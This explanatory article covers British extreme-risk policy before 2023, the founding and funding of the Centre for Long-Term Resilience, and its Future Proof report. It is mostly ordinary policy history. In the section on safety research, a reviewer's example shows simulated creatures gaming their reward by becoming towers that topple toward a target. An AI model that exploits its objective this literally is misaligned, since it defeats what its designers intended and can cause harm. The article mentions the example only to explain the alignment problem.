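# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and British AI safety policy before the Frontier AI Taskforce

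## British policy on AI and extreme risks up to 2021

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a small London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks, meaning threats with a global reach, such as engineered pandemics or artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Between March and November 2023 the government moved from light-touch regulation of AI to a programme on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It set up a £100 million taskforce, an international summit and a state institute for testing models. Some people attribute the speed of this change to groundwork that CLTR and its close collaborators had laid in government. Judging that claim requires knowing where policy stood beforehand. In 2021 the government had an elaborate system for ranking national risks, whose weaknesses the COVID-19 pandemic had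 just exposed. It also had a handful of AI bodies, which dealt mostly with ethics and growth and had very little connection to the risk system.

### How the government ranked and owned risks

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the government's classified ranking of the most serious threats and hazards facing the United Kingdom. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other ministries, produced it every two years through its Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The 2019 edition listed about 130 risks, according to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords special committee. The Cabinet Office also published a shorter version, the National Risk Register, for local emergency planners, businesses and the public.

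Each risk went through the same steps. A department scanned its own field (the environment ministry looked at environmental hazards, for instance) and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which falls between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. The Secretariat brought in independent experts to challenge the scenario. The department then scored it, and chief scientific advisers and ministers signed it off.

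Departments scored likelihood by estimating the chance of the scenario occurring within a year and placing it in one of five bands. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), each band was about five times as probable as the one before, though the House of Lords committee, citing the Cabinet Office, gave a factor of ten for the classified ranking. For impact, officials scored seven kinds of damage, including deaths and harm to foreign relations, on a scale of 0 to 5 and combined the scores. The published indicators for the highest level included more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and losses above £10 billion, so a disaster that killed two thousand people could get the same impact rating as one that killed two million.

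The method also kept very large, very uncertain dangers out of view by deliberately leaving highly unlikely variations out of its scenarios and by using a short time horizon. BBC News' *Coronavirus is here. What else should we be worried about?*, published before the 2020 edition, reported that the 2017 register covered events with at least a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening in Britain within five years. Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had warned that officials needed to look further ahead than that. The 2020 edition looked only two years ahead, and none of the 38 groups of risks on its chart concerned AI.

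Each risk had a lead department, whose secretary of state was accountable for the plans. The Secretariat acted as a referee but had no power to audit a department's preparations or question its plans. A risk that no department clearly covered could therefore end up with nobody responsible for it. *Future Proof*, CLTR's report on British resilience, argued that many extreme risks were in this position (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021).

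### Why Covid-19 discredited the system

Since the first National Risk Register in 2008, the government had named a pandemic as the most serious threat to the country, but it planned for influenza. The 2017 register estimated up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu and up to 100 from a newly emerging infectious disease. BBC News noted that the register offered little evidence for either figure.

The smaller number became the usual example cited against the whole method. Ord and colleagues used it in June 2021 and attributed it to "the most recent" register. The House of Lords committee traced it to the September 2017 edition, which the government had replaced in December 2020. The criticism of the estimate still holds despite this error, because the 2017 edition was in force when COVID-19 arrived.

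A reasonable worst case is a planning tool, not a prediction, so a wrong number alone would not show that the system was flawed. Some argued at the time that preparing for flu and preparing for a coronavirus differ little in practice. If so, a country ready for 750,000 flu deaths should have coped better than Britain did, and the fault lay in the plans rather than the list of risks. Ord and colleagues pointed out that the flu strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. Nobody at the centre of government had the authority to send a department's plan back.

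The peers criticised both. They wrote that other countries had admired the British approach before 2020, but that the NSRA was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". They found a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks, a failure to account for one disaster causing another, and far too much secrecy. David Alexander, a professor of disaster reduction who later advised the committee, had told BBC News that an official once let him read three pages of the 300-page classified assessment while someone looked over his shoulder.

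### What the Integrated Review promised

Ministers had promised changes before the peers reported. The UK Government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (March 2021), better known as the Integrated Review, set out security, defence, development and foreign policy. It made resilience one of four overarching objectives and said that the government would start developing a national resilience strategy that year. The strategy was to cover risks of every kind, "including low-probability, catastrophic-impact events". A review of the NSRA's method, already under way, would look at how risks interact and compound.

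This was an opening for people worried about extreme risks, and Ord and colleagues quoted the phrase with approval. But it was a weak commitment. The phrase appears at the end of one sentence, under one of five priority actions, and is not defined. In the Review's list of spending decisions, the resilience money went to areas such as vaccines, flood defences and climate programmes, plus £9.3 million for the government's crisis rooms and a new Situation Centre to supply live data. No item dealt with catastrophic risks as a class.

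In July 2021, the Cabinet Office asked the public for views on the resilience strategy. Its *Resilience Strategy Call for Evidence* had a short section on handling catastrophic and complex risks. In their reply, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Cambridge researchers Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) welcomed the section and asked the government to add the subject to the strategy's opening vision.

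The Review presented AI chiefly as an asset. The prime minister wanted Britain to have a leading edge in AI by 2030, and the defence settlement paid for research into "AI and other battle-winning technologies". Ord and colleagues called the Review "surprisingly light on AI", but noted that it announced a national AI strategy and a centre to speed up adoption.

### The AI bodies

Three bodies did most of the government's thinking on AI before 2021:

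- The Office for Artificial Intelligence, which the business and digital ministries ran jointly, looked after policy for the industry and the uptake of AI.
- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation advised ministers on the ethics of data and AI, and monitored developments in an exercise called the AI Barometer.
- The AI Council, a committee of experts from outside government, published a roadmap for making Britain the best place in the world to research and use AI. Its members valued good regulation largely because it would build public trust.

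The data protection regulator also had a framework for auditing AI systems and guidance on how to explain automated decisions to the people they affect, and a fellowship programme named after Alan Turing funded some research on safety and robustness. British officials in these years usually took safe AI to mean accurate, fair and transparent AI. Ord and colleagues wrote that policymakers often raised bias, transparency and accountability, but that the government spent very little on foreseeing or reducing "the full spectrum of risks that AI safety researchers are concerned about".

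That description comes from interested parties. The three specialists who contributed the report's AI chapter worked at Cambridge, Oxford and the AI company OpenAI, one sat on CLTR's board, and all wanted the government to do more. But they praised its "laudable proactivity" in setting up the bodies and rated its attention to AI amber, meaning some focus but a limited one. The House of Lords committee also took evidence on AI as one of its case studies of national risk in its sessions of 2020 and 2021.

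### The academic centres, effective altruism and longtermism

The researchers who studied the larger dangers worked mainly at two universities. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, had groups working on biosecurity and AI governance. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Lord Rees co-founded, studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

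Their vocabulary later appeared in policy papers. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, the Cambridge centre's submission to the peers, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause significant loss of life or value across the globe. Key works put the threshold at the death of a tenth of the human population or, in looser definitions, at ten million deaths. An existential risk is one that could end humanity early or permanently and drastically destroy its potential. "Extreme risk" covers both, and Ord and colleagues adopted this usage. The House of Lords committee used the term more loosely, for high-impact events at "global, national or regional levels", so a minister could endorse work on extreme risks while thinking of events no larger than a power grid failure.

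Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher and first-named author of *Future Proof*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.9 per cent in any five years, or some 180 times the register's old threshold of 1 in 20,000. The even spread is a crude assumption, because Ord expects much of the danger to come from technologies that do not exist yet, and the estimate is his own judgement. Even so, the comparison shows that the threshold did not keep such risks out of the register. Officials and their chosen experts left them out because they either found the scenarios implausible or expected them too late to count.

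Many people in this field had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It took shape around Oxford from about 2009, and Ord was one of its founders. Its donors first became known for funding global health and later put large sums into reducing existential risk.

Longtermism, which developed within the movement, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as living ones and that there could be vastly more of them, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be very valuable. Critics reply that nobody can estimate such small changes in probability, and that the argument can draw money and attention away from people who need help now.

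### How an outside body could reach officials

Outside groups could put their views to the government in several ways, of which public consultation was the most open. The UK Government issued a call for evidence for the Integrated Review in August 2020 and received more than 450 submissions, which officials catalogued and passed to policymakers. The Cambridge researchers' reply on resilience the following year ran to more than thirty pages. A consultation leaves a dated public document, which helps anyone tracing an idea later, but each reply competes with hundreds of others for attention.

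Select committees, groups of MPs or peers who question ministers and outside witnesses, gave fewer people a better hearing. The peers who examined risk planning received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions. They also spoke privately with two successive ministers about possible changes to the NSRA. In their submission, Avin and colleagues asked the committee to ensure that any government risk assessment process could handle global catastrophic and existential risks.

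The committee had existing ties to the field. Lord Rees was one of its twelve members, as was Lord Browne, a former defence secretary and a visiting researcher at the Cambridge centre. Both wrote endorsements that appeared at the front of *Future Proof*. Cassidy Nelson, an Oxford biosecurity researcher and CLTR board member, gave oral evidence. Because of these connections, agreement between the peers and CLTR carries less weight than it would if they had been independent of each other.

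Officials also sought outside advice. While preparing the Integrated Review, they held five discussion sessions and three roundtables with academics and other experts, and senior civil servants made a "virtual tour" of think tanks. In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned an external review of the NSRA's method, which became the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*.

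Secondments and fellowships bring outsiders into the civil service for a fixed period. Secondees can help write policy, which they could not do through a submission. The prime minister's office ran an innovation fellowship to attract technical talent, but Ord and colleagues still judged AI expertise across the government "sorely lacking" in 2021.

Outside experts also briefed officials privately. Avin and colleagues mention "in-depth discussions" with the departments that assess risk, and Ord had advised the prime minister's office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. CLTR ended its report's summary by inviting officials to meet its experts or book a policy workshop. Private briefing is a cheap and quick route for a small organisation, but it is also the hardest to reconstruct afterwards. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside bodies, but not those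 of the middle-ranking officials who draft most policy.

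## How the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was founded, funded and connected

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, two former civil servants, founded CLTR to bring research on extreme risks to the officials who write policy. Before British AI policy shifted in 2023, it raised a little over $4 million, about two thirds of it from one donor. Most of the donors publish their grants, so these sums are fairly easy to check. CLTR's dealings with officials are much harder to verify, and its own account is the only evidence for several of its methods.

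### The founding date

CLTR was incorporated as a company on 11 November 2019, though accounts of its founding variously give 2019, 2020 and 2021. It was first called Alpenglow, which is still its legal name. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a profile by a business-data service, gives the incorporation date, and Companies House's *Company Overview for ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED (12308171)* lists Mercer as a director from the same day.

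The later dates probably reflect later steps in setting it up. Three outside directors joined in February and March 2020, which may be when serious work began. Dannreuther became a director only in December 2020. In 2021 the organisation took its present name and published *Future Proof*, so people who first came across it then could easily think it started that year.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's (CLTR) *About* page puts its founding "five years ago", but the page is undated. It mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so CLTR could have written it in any year since then, and "five years ago" could fit all three founding dates.

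The legal record makes November 2019 the safest founding date for CLTR. The first known cases of COVID-19 date from December 2019, so the founders cannot have been responding to the pandemic. They wrote on their website that they founded CLTR because urgent political business constantly draws policymakers away from long-term problems. The pandemic then gave officials a reason to listen to that argument.

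### Founders, directors and staff

Both founders had worked in government. CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk, published short author profiles of them for *Future Proof*. Mercer trained as a lawyer and joined the senior management of a London public affairs consultancy, where his clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. After that he was head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, then the ministry for overseas aid, and also worked as a policy adviser and speechwriter in the secretary of state's office.

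According to CSER, Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office. She had also held a policy post at the aid ministry. While in government she co-founded HIPE, a grassroots group that uses data and evidence to help civil servants have the most impact in their careers.

Neither founder came from AI policy. They did know how departments make decisions. CLTR's first directors supplied the subject knowledge:

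- Niel Bowerman, whose occupation Companies House gives as AI policy specialist, served from February 2020 to February 2024. He had worked on AI policy careers at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the effective altruism movement.
- Jade Leung, a researcher in Oxford who later took a senior post in the government's AI safety unit, served from March 2020 to December 2022.
- Cassidy Nelson, the Oxford biosecurity researcher who gave evidence to the House of Lords committee, served from March 2020 to May 2023.

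CLTR therefore had people who understood AI on its board three years before the 2023 turn, but it was not mainly an AI organisation. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects linked to effective altruism, noted in its *May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021) that CLTR had also looked a little into British policy on global development and animal welfare.

The fund described CLTR's aim as bringing policymakers together with people who research "crucial considerations regarding the long-run future". On its website, CLTR describes resilience to extreme risks as an insurance policy and lists effective altruism, private-sector risk management and social justice among its influences. The two accounts are compatible, but the fund's seems written for longtermist donors and CLTR's for officials.

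For its first two years, CLTR had no staff besides its two founders. In December 2021 it hired Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher from Cambridge who had contributed to *Future Proof*, and Gabriella Overödder, who later became chief of staff. The founders had therefore produced *Future Proof* with a group of outside academics, and CLTR had an AI specialist on its staff for only about fifteen months before March 2023.

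Endole lists fifteen employees at the Centre for the year to November 2024, and its figures imply eight for the year before. Richard Parr, a consultant, and Anna-Joy Rickard, a foreign policy adviser, joined the board in the second half of 2023. Overödder and Piers Millett, another contributor to *Future Proof*, joined in November 2024, and Dannreuther left at the end of that year.

### Who paid for it

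Most of CLTR's known funding came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises giving by Jaan Tallinn and a few other donors and publishes a list of every grant. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and co-founded CSER. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, describes its later grant in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023). Open Philanthropy, a large foundation backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, describes its later grant in *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*.

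Two gifts appear only in CLTR's annual report for 2022. The entry *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, summarises the report's account of them.

| When | Donor | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | Before the 2023 turn |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,013,000 | Before |
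| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through the same fund | $885,000 | Before |
| First half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn, through the same fund | $908,000 | Before |
| By February 2023 | A private foundation, unnamed | Over £1 million | Before |
| By February 2023 | Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | Before |
| Second half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute ($769,000) and Jaan Tallinn ($60,000) | $829,000 | **After** |
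| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through the same fund | $1,083,000 | **After** |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, plus a match of up to £3 million | **After** |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through the same fund | $527,000, plus $38,000 listed separately | **After** |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, through the same fund | $432,000, plus $650,000 listed separately | **After** |

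Tallinn's three early grants total $2,806,000. Together with the other gifts from before the turn, they bring the amount CLTR had raised to about $4.3 million, at roughly $1.30 to the pound. It is unclear who funded the period between November 2019 and the spring of 2021.

The EA Infrastructure Fund's grant appears to have been $100,000, although some accounts give $300,000. The lower figure is in the fund's report and in the version on its own website, EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021), which dates the payment to 2 April 2021. The EA Forum entry gives the same figure in a count up to June 2022. The higher figure may come from a possible follow-up grant. The fund called its grant "preliminary" and planned to investigate a larger one in the next round if CLTR still had a funding gap. Tallinn's first grant, ten times as large as the fund's, probably filled that gap.

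The private foundation's gift is the least certain of the early ones, because no donor has published it. The EA Forum entry describes a foundation that focuses on impact investing, social responsibility and grants that benefit low- and middle-income countries. CLTR published its annual report on 22 February 2023, so the foundation had at least committed the money before the turn began. The gift is also the only large early one from a donor not known for an interest in existential risk.

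The dates of the grants fit CLTR's growth. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), a notice on the EA Forum, gave the end of November 2021 as the payment date for the second round. CLTR hired Whittlestone and Overödder the next month. The fund's list shows no grants to CLTR in the second half of 2022 or the first half of 2023, so CLTR was operating on money it had already raised when ministers began to change course.

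CLTR's groundwork up to March 2023 probably cost a good deal less than the gifts it had raised by then, which come to roughly £3.3 million at the same exchange rate. According to Endole, CLTR had £3.84 million in the bank at the end of November 2024, up £1.08 million over the year, so it held about £2.76 million a year earlier. Some of that earlier balance may have come from new donations during 2023.

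Donors gave more after the turn than before it. Grants from late 2023 and 2024 total about $7 million, excluding Open Philanthropy's match. This money came too late to help bring about the turn, so estimates of what the turn cost philanthropists should exclude it, along with most of the fifteen employees Endole counted in 2024.

CLTR calls itself independent and non-partisan, and its known donors include no political party or company. But its donors, directors and outside authors mostly came from one intellectual community. The Centre for Effective Altruism received the first three Tallinn grants on CLTR's behalf. Tallinn also funded several of CLTR's collaborators. In 2021 he gave $145,000 to CSER, $171,000 to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations (a group of MPs and peers) and $591,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, then closely tied to Oxford. An official who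 heard similar advice from all four groups might not have realised how much of their money came from the same person.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly collects and assesses applications so that donors can decide where to give. Its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains the method, called the S-Process (short for "simulation process").

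Each round has a panel of five or six "recommenders". Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for every applicant, given the money it already has. This estimate is called a marginal value function. For a small think tank, it might start high, because the first few hundred thousand dollars pay the founders, and fall close to zero at $1.5 million. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their estimates.

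The donors similarly estimate how valuable it would be to delegate more of their money to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money among the recommenders, and the donors can adjust the results before settling on the grants.

Delegation produces different results from a vote. If five recommenders see no value in an organisation and a sixth sees a great deal, averaging their scores would leave it with little, but under delegation the sixth recommender's share can still go to it. The fund says it designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about.

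CLTR's $1,013,000 grant was the third-largest in a round worth about $9.8 million. If the donors had trusted the six recommenders equally, each would have directed about $1.6 million, so one enthusiastic recommender could have accounted for the whole grant. That limits how much CLTR's grants can be treated as evidence of its quality. The fund does not publish the actual shares or the recommenders' reasons.

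Other details count in CLTR's favour. In the first round, each recommender could veto the group's official endorsement of a grant, and nobody vetoed CLTR's. CLTR received about a tenth of the money in each of the next two rounds. The panel had partly changed by then. Of the three recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), only Oliver Habryka was among the four named for the first round. In the third round, recommenders could publicly disown a grant by having it marked with an asterisk. The only grant marked this way in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list (2022) is not CLTR's.

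Several people who had thought hard about existential risk judged CLTR a good use of money three times in a row. But the recommenders who agreed to be named were mostly known for their work on AI risk or science funding, and British officials would have been better placed to judge whether CLTR was influencing policy.

### Why general support suited the work

Tallinn and the later donors gave general support, which an organisation can spend on any of its work. This suited the kind of work CLTR was doing, but it was not a sign of special confidence in CLTR, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave nearly all its grants in these rounds on the same terms.

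A project grant pays for something that the applicant can describe in advance, such as a report or a conference. Advisers to officials can rarely plan their work this way, because the government decides when it wants advice. In 2021 the review of the NSRA, the Integrated Review and the resilience consultation all came within seven months. An organisation with flexible money could respond to each without going back to its donors, and hire people before it knew which review or consultation they would work on.

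General support also paid for work that gave donors nothing to inspect, such as conversations with officials or comments on drafts, though this work may matter a great deal. Max Daniel, one of the EA Infrastructure Fund's managers, made a related point in the 2021 report while assessing a different applicant. He was sceptical of broad attempts to improve institutions and thought progress on AI governance had come largely from people who worked on it full-time and made "large upfront investments" in specialised knowledge and networks. He gave Bowerman's work at 80,000 Hours as an example.

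The drawback is that nobody outside CLTR can work out how much of Tallinn's $2.8 million went on AI rather than biosecurity or risk management. The EA Infrastructure Fund worried that research on the long-term future might not produce enough specific policy recommendations for CLTR to pass on. The founders' access would then be of little use, because they would have nothing concrete to ask for.

### How CLTR reached officials

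The founders' careers gave them a reason to know people in several departments, but nobody has published a list of the officials they contacted. The CSER profiles are not independent evidence, since CSER's researchers wrote *Future Proof* with the founders. The closest thing to an outside opinion comes from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which wrote that CLTR seemed successful "in getting connected to relevant researchers and policymakers" and was in the early stages of seeing concrete results. The fund wrote this before *Future Proof* came out, so it is good evidence that CLTR already had some connections. But the fund was a sympathetic donor that shows its reports to grantees before publishing them, and it named no officials.

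CLTR says on its website that its office is "in the heart of Whitehall", the district where most ministries have their headquarters. The company register gives only a postal address in Covent Garden, which neither confirms nor contradicts this. The website does not give the office's opening date. An office nearby makes it easier to meet officials, but many organisations with no influence have one.

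Briefings and workshops were the core of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's (CLTR's) work, but the evidence for them before 2023 comes almost entirely from CLTR itself. CLTR says on its *Our Work* page, which covers the spring of 2024, that much of its work consisted of "workshops, briefings and reports for the UK Government". The examples it names are from that spring, when it contributed to a roundtable with Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, and briefed representatives of the Labour Party, then in opposition. The published lists of ministers' meetings could confirm the roundtable, but not CLTR's earlier contacts with ordinary officials.

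Red-teaming a policy means looking for its weaknesses as an opponent would, preferably before it is final. The EA Forum entry lists this among CLTR's services but gives no examples. The most specific claim dates from 2024, when CLTR said it had sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks. The government could confirm this by releasing the correspondence. If CLTR did similar work before 2023, it would be among the most direct and least visible ways of shaping policy.

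The EA Forum entry also says that CLTR helped place specialists in government. A placement is easier to confirm than a briefing, because the person usually has a job title and often a public profile. CLTR's web pages do not name anyone it placed. If someone from its circle joined the government, as Leung did, that alone would not show that CLTR arranged it, since the person might have applied independently.

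**Consultations and inquiries.** CLTR's written submissions provide the firmest evidence, because those to Parliament are public and dated. CLTR's own list of past work includes these items from before the turn:

- 1 June 2021: the *Future Proof* report
- 8 August 2022: evidence to the government's Future of Compute Review, on the country's computing capacity
- 22 September 2022: three sets of policy proposals, on AI, biosecurity and risk management
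- 28 November 2022: evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into the governance of AI
- 3 December 2022: evidence to an inquiry into the update of the Integrated Review
- 16 February 2023: a paper on resilience to future pandemics

The evidence on AI governance is dated two days before the release of ChatGPT, so CLTR was already pressing the subject before it became fashionable. The list has a gap of fourteen months after *Future Proof*, and all the AI papers it includes from between *Future Proof* and the turn are dated within four months of one another. CLTR presents these items as examples, so the gap does not prove that it did nothing. Other evidence is needed to show that officials read the submissions or changed anything because of them.

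CLTR published its annual report for 2021 in August 2022 and its report for 2022 in February 2023. These reports are more useful than anything it wrote later because they predate the summit and the taskforce, so CLTR could not have shaped them to claim credit for either. Still, annual reports help a think tank raise money, so their claims of influence need the same checks as any others.

Lord Rees and Lord Browne publicly supported *Future Proof*, though both had ties to CSER. Their backing made the report look respectable to officials who had never heard of CLTR. It probably did less to help CLTR reach ministers, because Browne had served in a Labour government and the ministers in office in 2021 were Conservatives.

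## What the Future Proof report recommended

Ord and colleagues published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021, a month before the government opened its consultation on resilience. It recommended that ministers reorganise how the government manages extreme risks and take fairly cheap measures on biosecurity, AI and research within twelve months. The costed measures came to about £53.4 million a year, including £2.3 million for those in the AI chapter. The report did not recommend that the government test companies' AI models before release, hold an AI summit or set up an AI safety institute, which were the main things it did on AI in 2023.

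### The case for acting after COVID-19

Ord and colleagues compared Britain in 2021 with Britain after the Second World War, when the country founded the National Health Service and helped to set up the United Nations. They argued that a government has a short period after a great disaster in which it can make changes that would normally take decades. Political scientists call this a policy window, when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Ord and colleagues expected public concern about the next catastrophe to fade, much as immunity fades after an infection.

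Future Proof was aimed at specific government decisions. Ministers had promised a national resilience strategy, an AI strategy and a review of biosecurity, and the Treasury was preparing a Comprehensive Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Most proposals therefore included a price or named a department. The report also warned against preparing only for another natural pandemic, since the next disaster might be quite different. It left out climate change and nuclear war, the best-known extreme risks, because policymakers already gave them more attention.

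Future Proof compared the cost of prevention with the cost of the pandemic, which it put at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. That figure was based on official forecasts of the government's deficit, as the forecast rose from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion in November. If a disaster on that scale happened once a century, it would cost an average of £3 billion a year, and spending £53.4 million a year would pay for itself by reducing that loss by just under 2 per cent. That is a small reduction, but the report did not estimate how much any of its measures would reduce the risk.

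### Where the one-in-six estimate comes from

The report repeated Ord's one-in-six estimate for the next century, which he had published in his book *The Precipice* (2020), but did not break it down. Ord, in *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the House of Lords committee in January 2021, had listed the parts:

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
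|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks that humans create | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks that humans create | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other harm to the environment | 1 in 1,000 for each of the three |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural causes together | About 1 in 10,000 |

These add up to about 19 per cent, slightly more than one in six, and AI accounts for more than half of the total. Ord told the peers that the figures were "rough personal estimates" and that other experts would differ. *Future Proof* attributed the total to him but left out this warning. Ord and Dannreuther did qualify the total, calling it "one rough estimate", in *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, an article for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's website.

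Nobody can check Ord's estimate against past events, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. It is more useful for showing which dangers he thinks matter most. A reader who thinks advanced AI carries almost no risk of extinction would halve Ord's total, but would still see a serious risk from engineered pandemics.

### The authors and their ratings

Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther were the lead authors, and eight specialists contributed to the chapters. Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung worked on AI, and Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett on biosecurity. Sam Hilton contributed the proposals on risk management and Haydn Belfield those on research funding. All of them except Leung, who worked at OpenAI, held a post or an affiliation at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or at CSER in Cambridge. The report therefore gives a good picture of what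 that community wanted from the government in 2021, but people from such a small circle do not provide independent support for one another's views.

*Future Proof* rated the government's attention to each subject with traffic-light colours. Green meant that the subject was already an extensive focus of policy, amber that it was a limited focus, and red that ministers almost entirely neglected it. Biosecurity got amber/red, AI and risk management got amber, and research funding got green/amber. The ratings describe the government's effort rather than the size of the danger, so AI could get a better rating than biosecurity even though Ord thought AI was three times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

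### The five AI recommendations

Future Proof's AI chapter divided the dangers into three kinds. Misuse means using AI for harmful purposes, such as making fake videos to disrupt politics. Accidents happen when systems behave in ways nobody intended, and they matter more as AI spreads into vehicles and power grids. Structural risks come from gradual changes AI makes to society, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies and states. The chapter also described human-level AI whose goals conflict with human values as an extreme risk in itself.

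Future Proof made five recommendations on AI. One was that the government should improve its ability to track progress in AI, at a cost of £600,000 a year. Either a new body or an enlarged team at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would develop ways to measure how capable AI systems were becoming and how they affected society. According to Ord's evidence to the peers, the money would pay for six senior officials at about £95,000 each, including office costs. They would also track where AI researchers worked and who had access to computing power.

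Future Proof recommended spending £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into government. It proposed a British version of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists with members of Congress. The British scheme would place specialists in Parliament and the civil service. The report also suggested permanent technical posts in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, a fund to help agencies pay experts' salaries, and AI training for existing officials.

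Two of the recommendations concerned the armed forces and had no price attached. The first was that the Ministry of Defence should promise to keep AI out of the systems that command and control nuclear weapons, and persuade other countries to do the same. Future Proof cited past near misses with nuclear weapons and argued that automation would raise the chance of an accidental launch for little benefit. It also recommended that Britain renounce cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems.

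The other military proposal was to bring the ministry's definition of lethal autonomous weapons closer to the one used by other governments. Under the existing definition, an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which would require something close to human intelligence. No weapon in development met that standard, so British diplomats could discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations without the term covering any real system.

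The remaining recommendation was to spend £200,000 a year stress-testing computer and AI systems. Testers would try to break a system during development, in early use, at regular intervals and before retirement, and friendly hackers would attack its software and trick its users. The proposal was meant for the government's own systems, especially military ones, although it resembles the model testing that the government began in 2023. At the salaries Ord used, the budget would have paid for about two people.

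### Computing power and safety research

The largest sum that *Future Proof* proposed for AI, in its chapter on research funding, was about £35 million a year for computing power, which researchers could use free or at a subsidised price. Many recent advances had needed more computing power than universities could afford, and the authors thought this pushed research towards short-term commercial aims. Work on the safety, security and alignment of AI would qualify, along with medical research, climate projects and open-source alternatives to commercial models. American policymakers were already looking into a similar scheme. Ord had proposed the fund in January 2021 without giving a cost, and *Future Proof* did not explain the £35 million figure.

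They also "strongly" recommended more public money for technical research on AI safety, but gave no figure. They wanted it to cover four problems:

- Alignment means designing training so that a system learns the goal its makers intended.
- Robustness means that a system keeps working in situations that differ from its training, including those an attacker has created.
- Interpretability means understanding the inner workings of a system well enough to know when to trust it.
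- Assurance means finding ways to demonstrate that a system is safe, since traditional engineering tests often do not work on modern AI.

Chivers, a science writer who reviewed the report for the website UnHerd, illustrated the alignment problem with an experiment in simulated evolution. Programmers rewarded virtual creatures for travelling from one point to another as fast as possible, hoping that they would develop interesting ways of moving. The creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over towards the target. A powerful system that followed its instructions this literally could do far more damage.

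On the day of the launch, Belfield and Tildy Stokes argued in *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer* that this research would reduce the risks from unsafe systems and make Britain more competitive. The second argument was probably more persuasive to a government that saw AI mainly as a source of growth.

### Biosecurity and risk management

The biosecurity chapter of Future Proof recommended that the government make one body, ideally a new National Centre for Biosecurity, responsible for every kind of biological threat, at a cost of £1 million a year. A further £1 million would pay for a council of officials, scientists and businesses, and for an officer to connect biologists with the security services. The chapter also recommended that DNA synthesis companies screen each order for dangerous pathogens.

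Future Proof recommended a one-off prize of £3 million for the first group to turn raw data from clinical metagenomics into results that doctors could use. Clinical metagenomics involves sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample and comparing it with a database of known pathogens. The test could therefore identify a new virus in the first few patients, and Future Proof estimated that each one would cost about £100.

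Most of the risk-management chapter concerned the "three lines of defence", a model that banks and other large companies use. Future Proof proposed that small units within departments manage particular extreme risks day to day. A Chief Risk Officer at the centre of government would oversee these units, assign each risk to a minister and check the plans. This would give the centre the authority over departments' plans that it had lacked in the pandemic. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit the whole system.

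*Future Proof* acknowledged that a new structure could become isolated from the rest of government, and proposed a committee to connect the three lines. It also suggested that the National Audit Office could do the auditing, as a cheaper alternative to the institute. A harder question is how an official could hold ministers to account, since ministers are senior to officials. Ord said the official would need strong public backing from politicians and the head of the civil service. That backing depends on the goodwill of whoever is in power.

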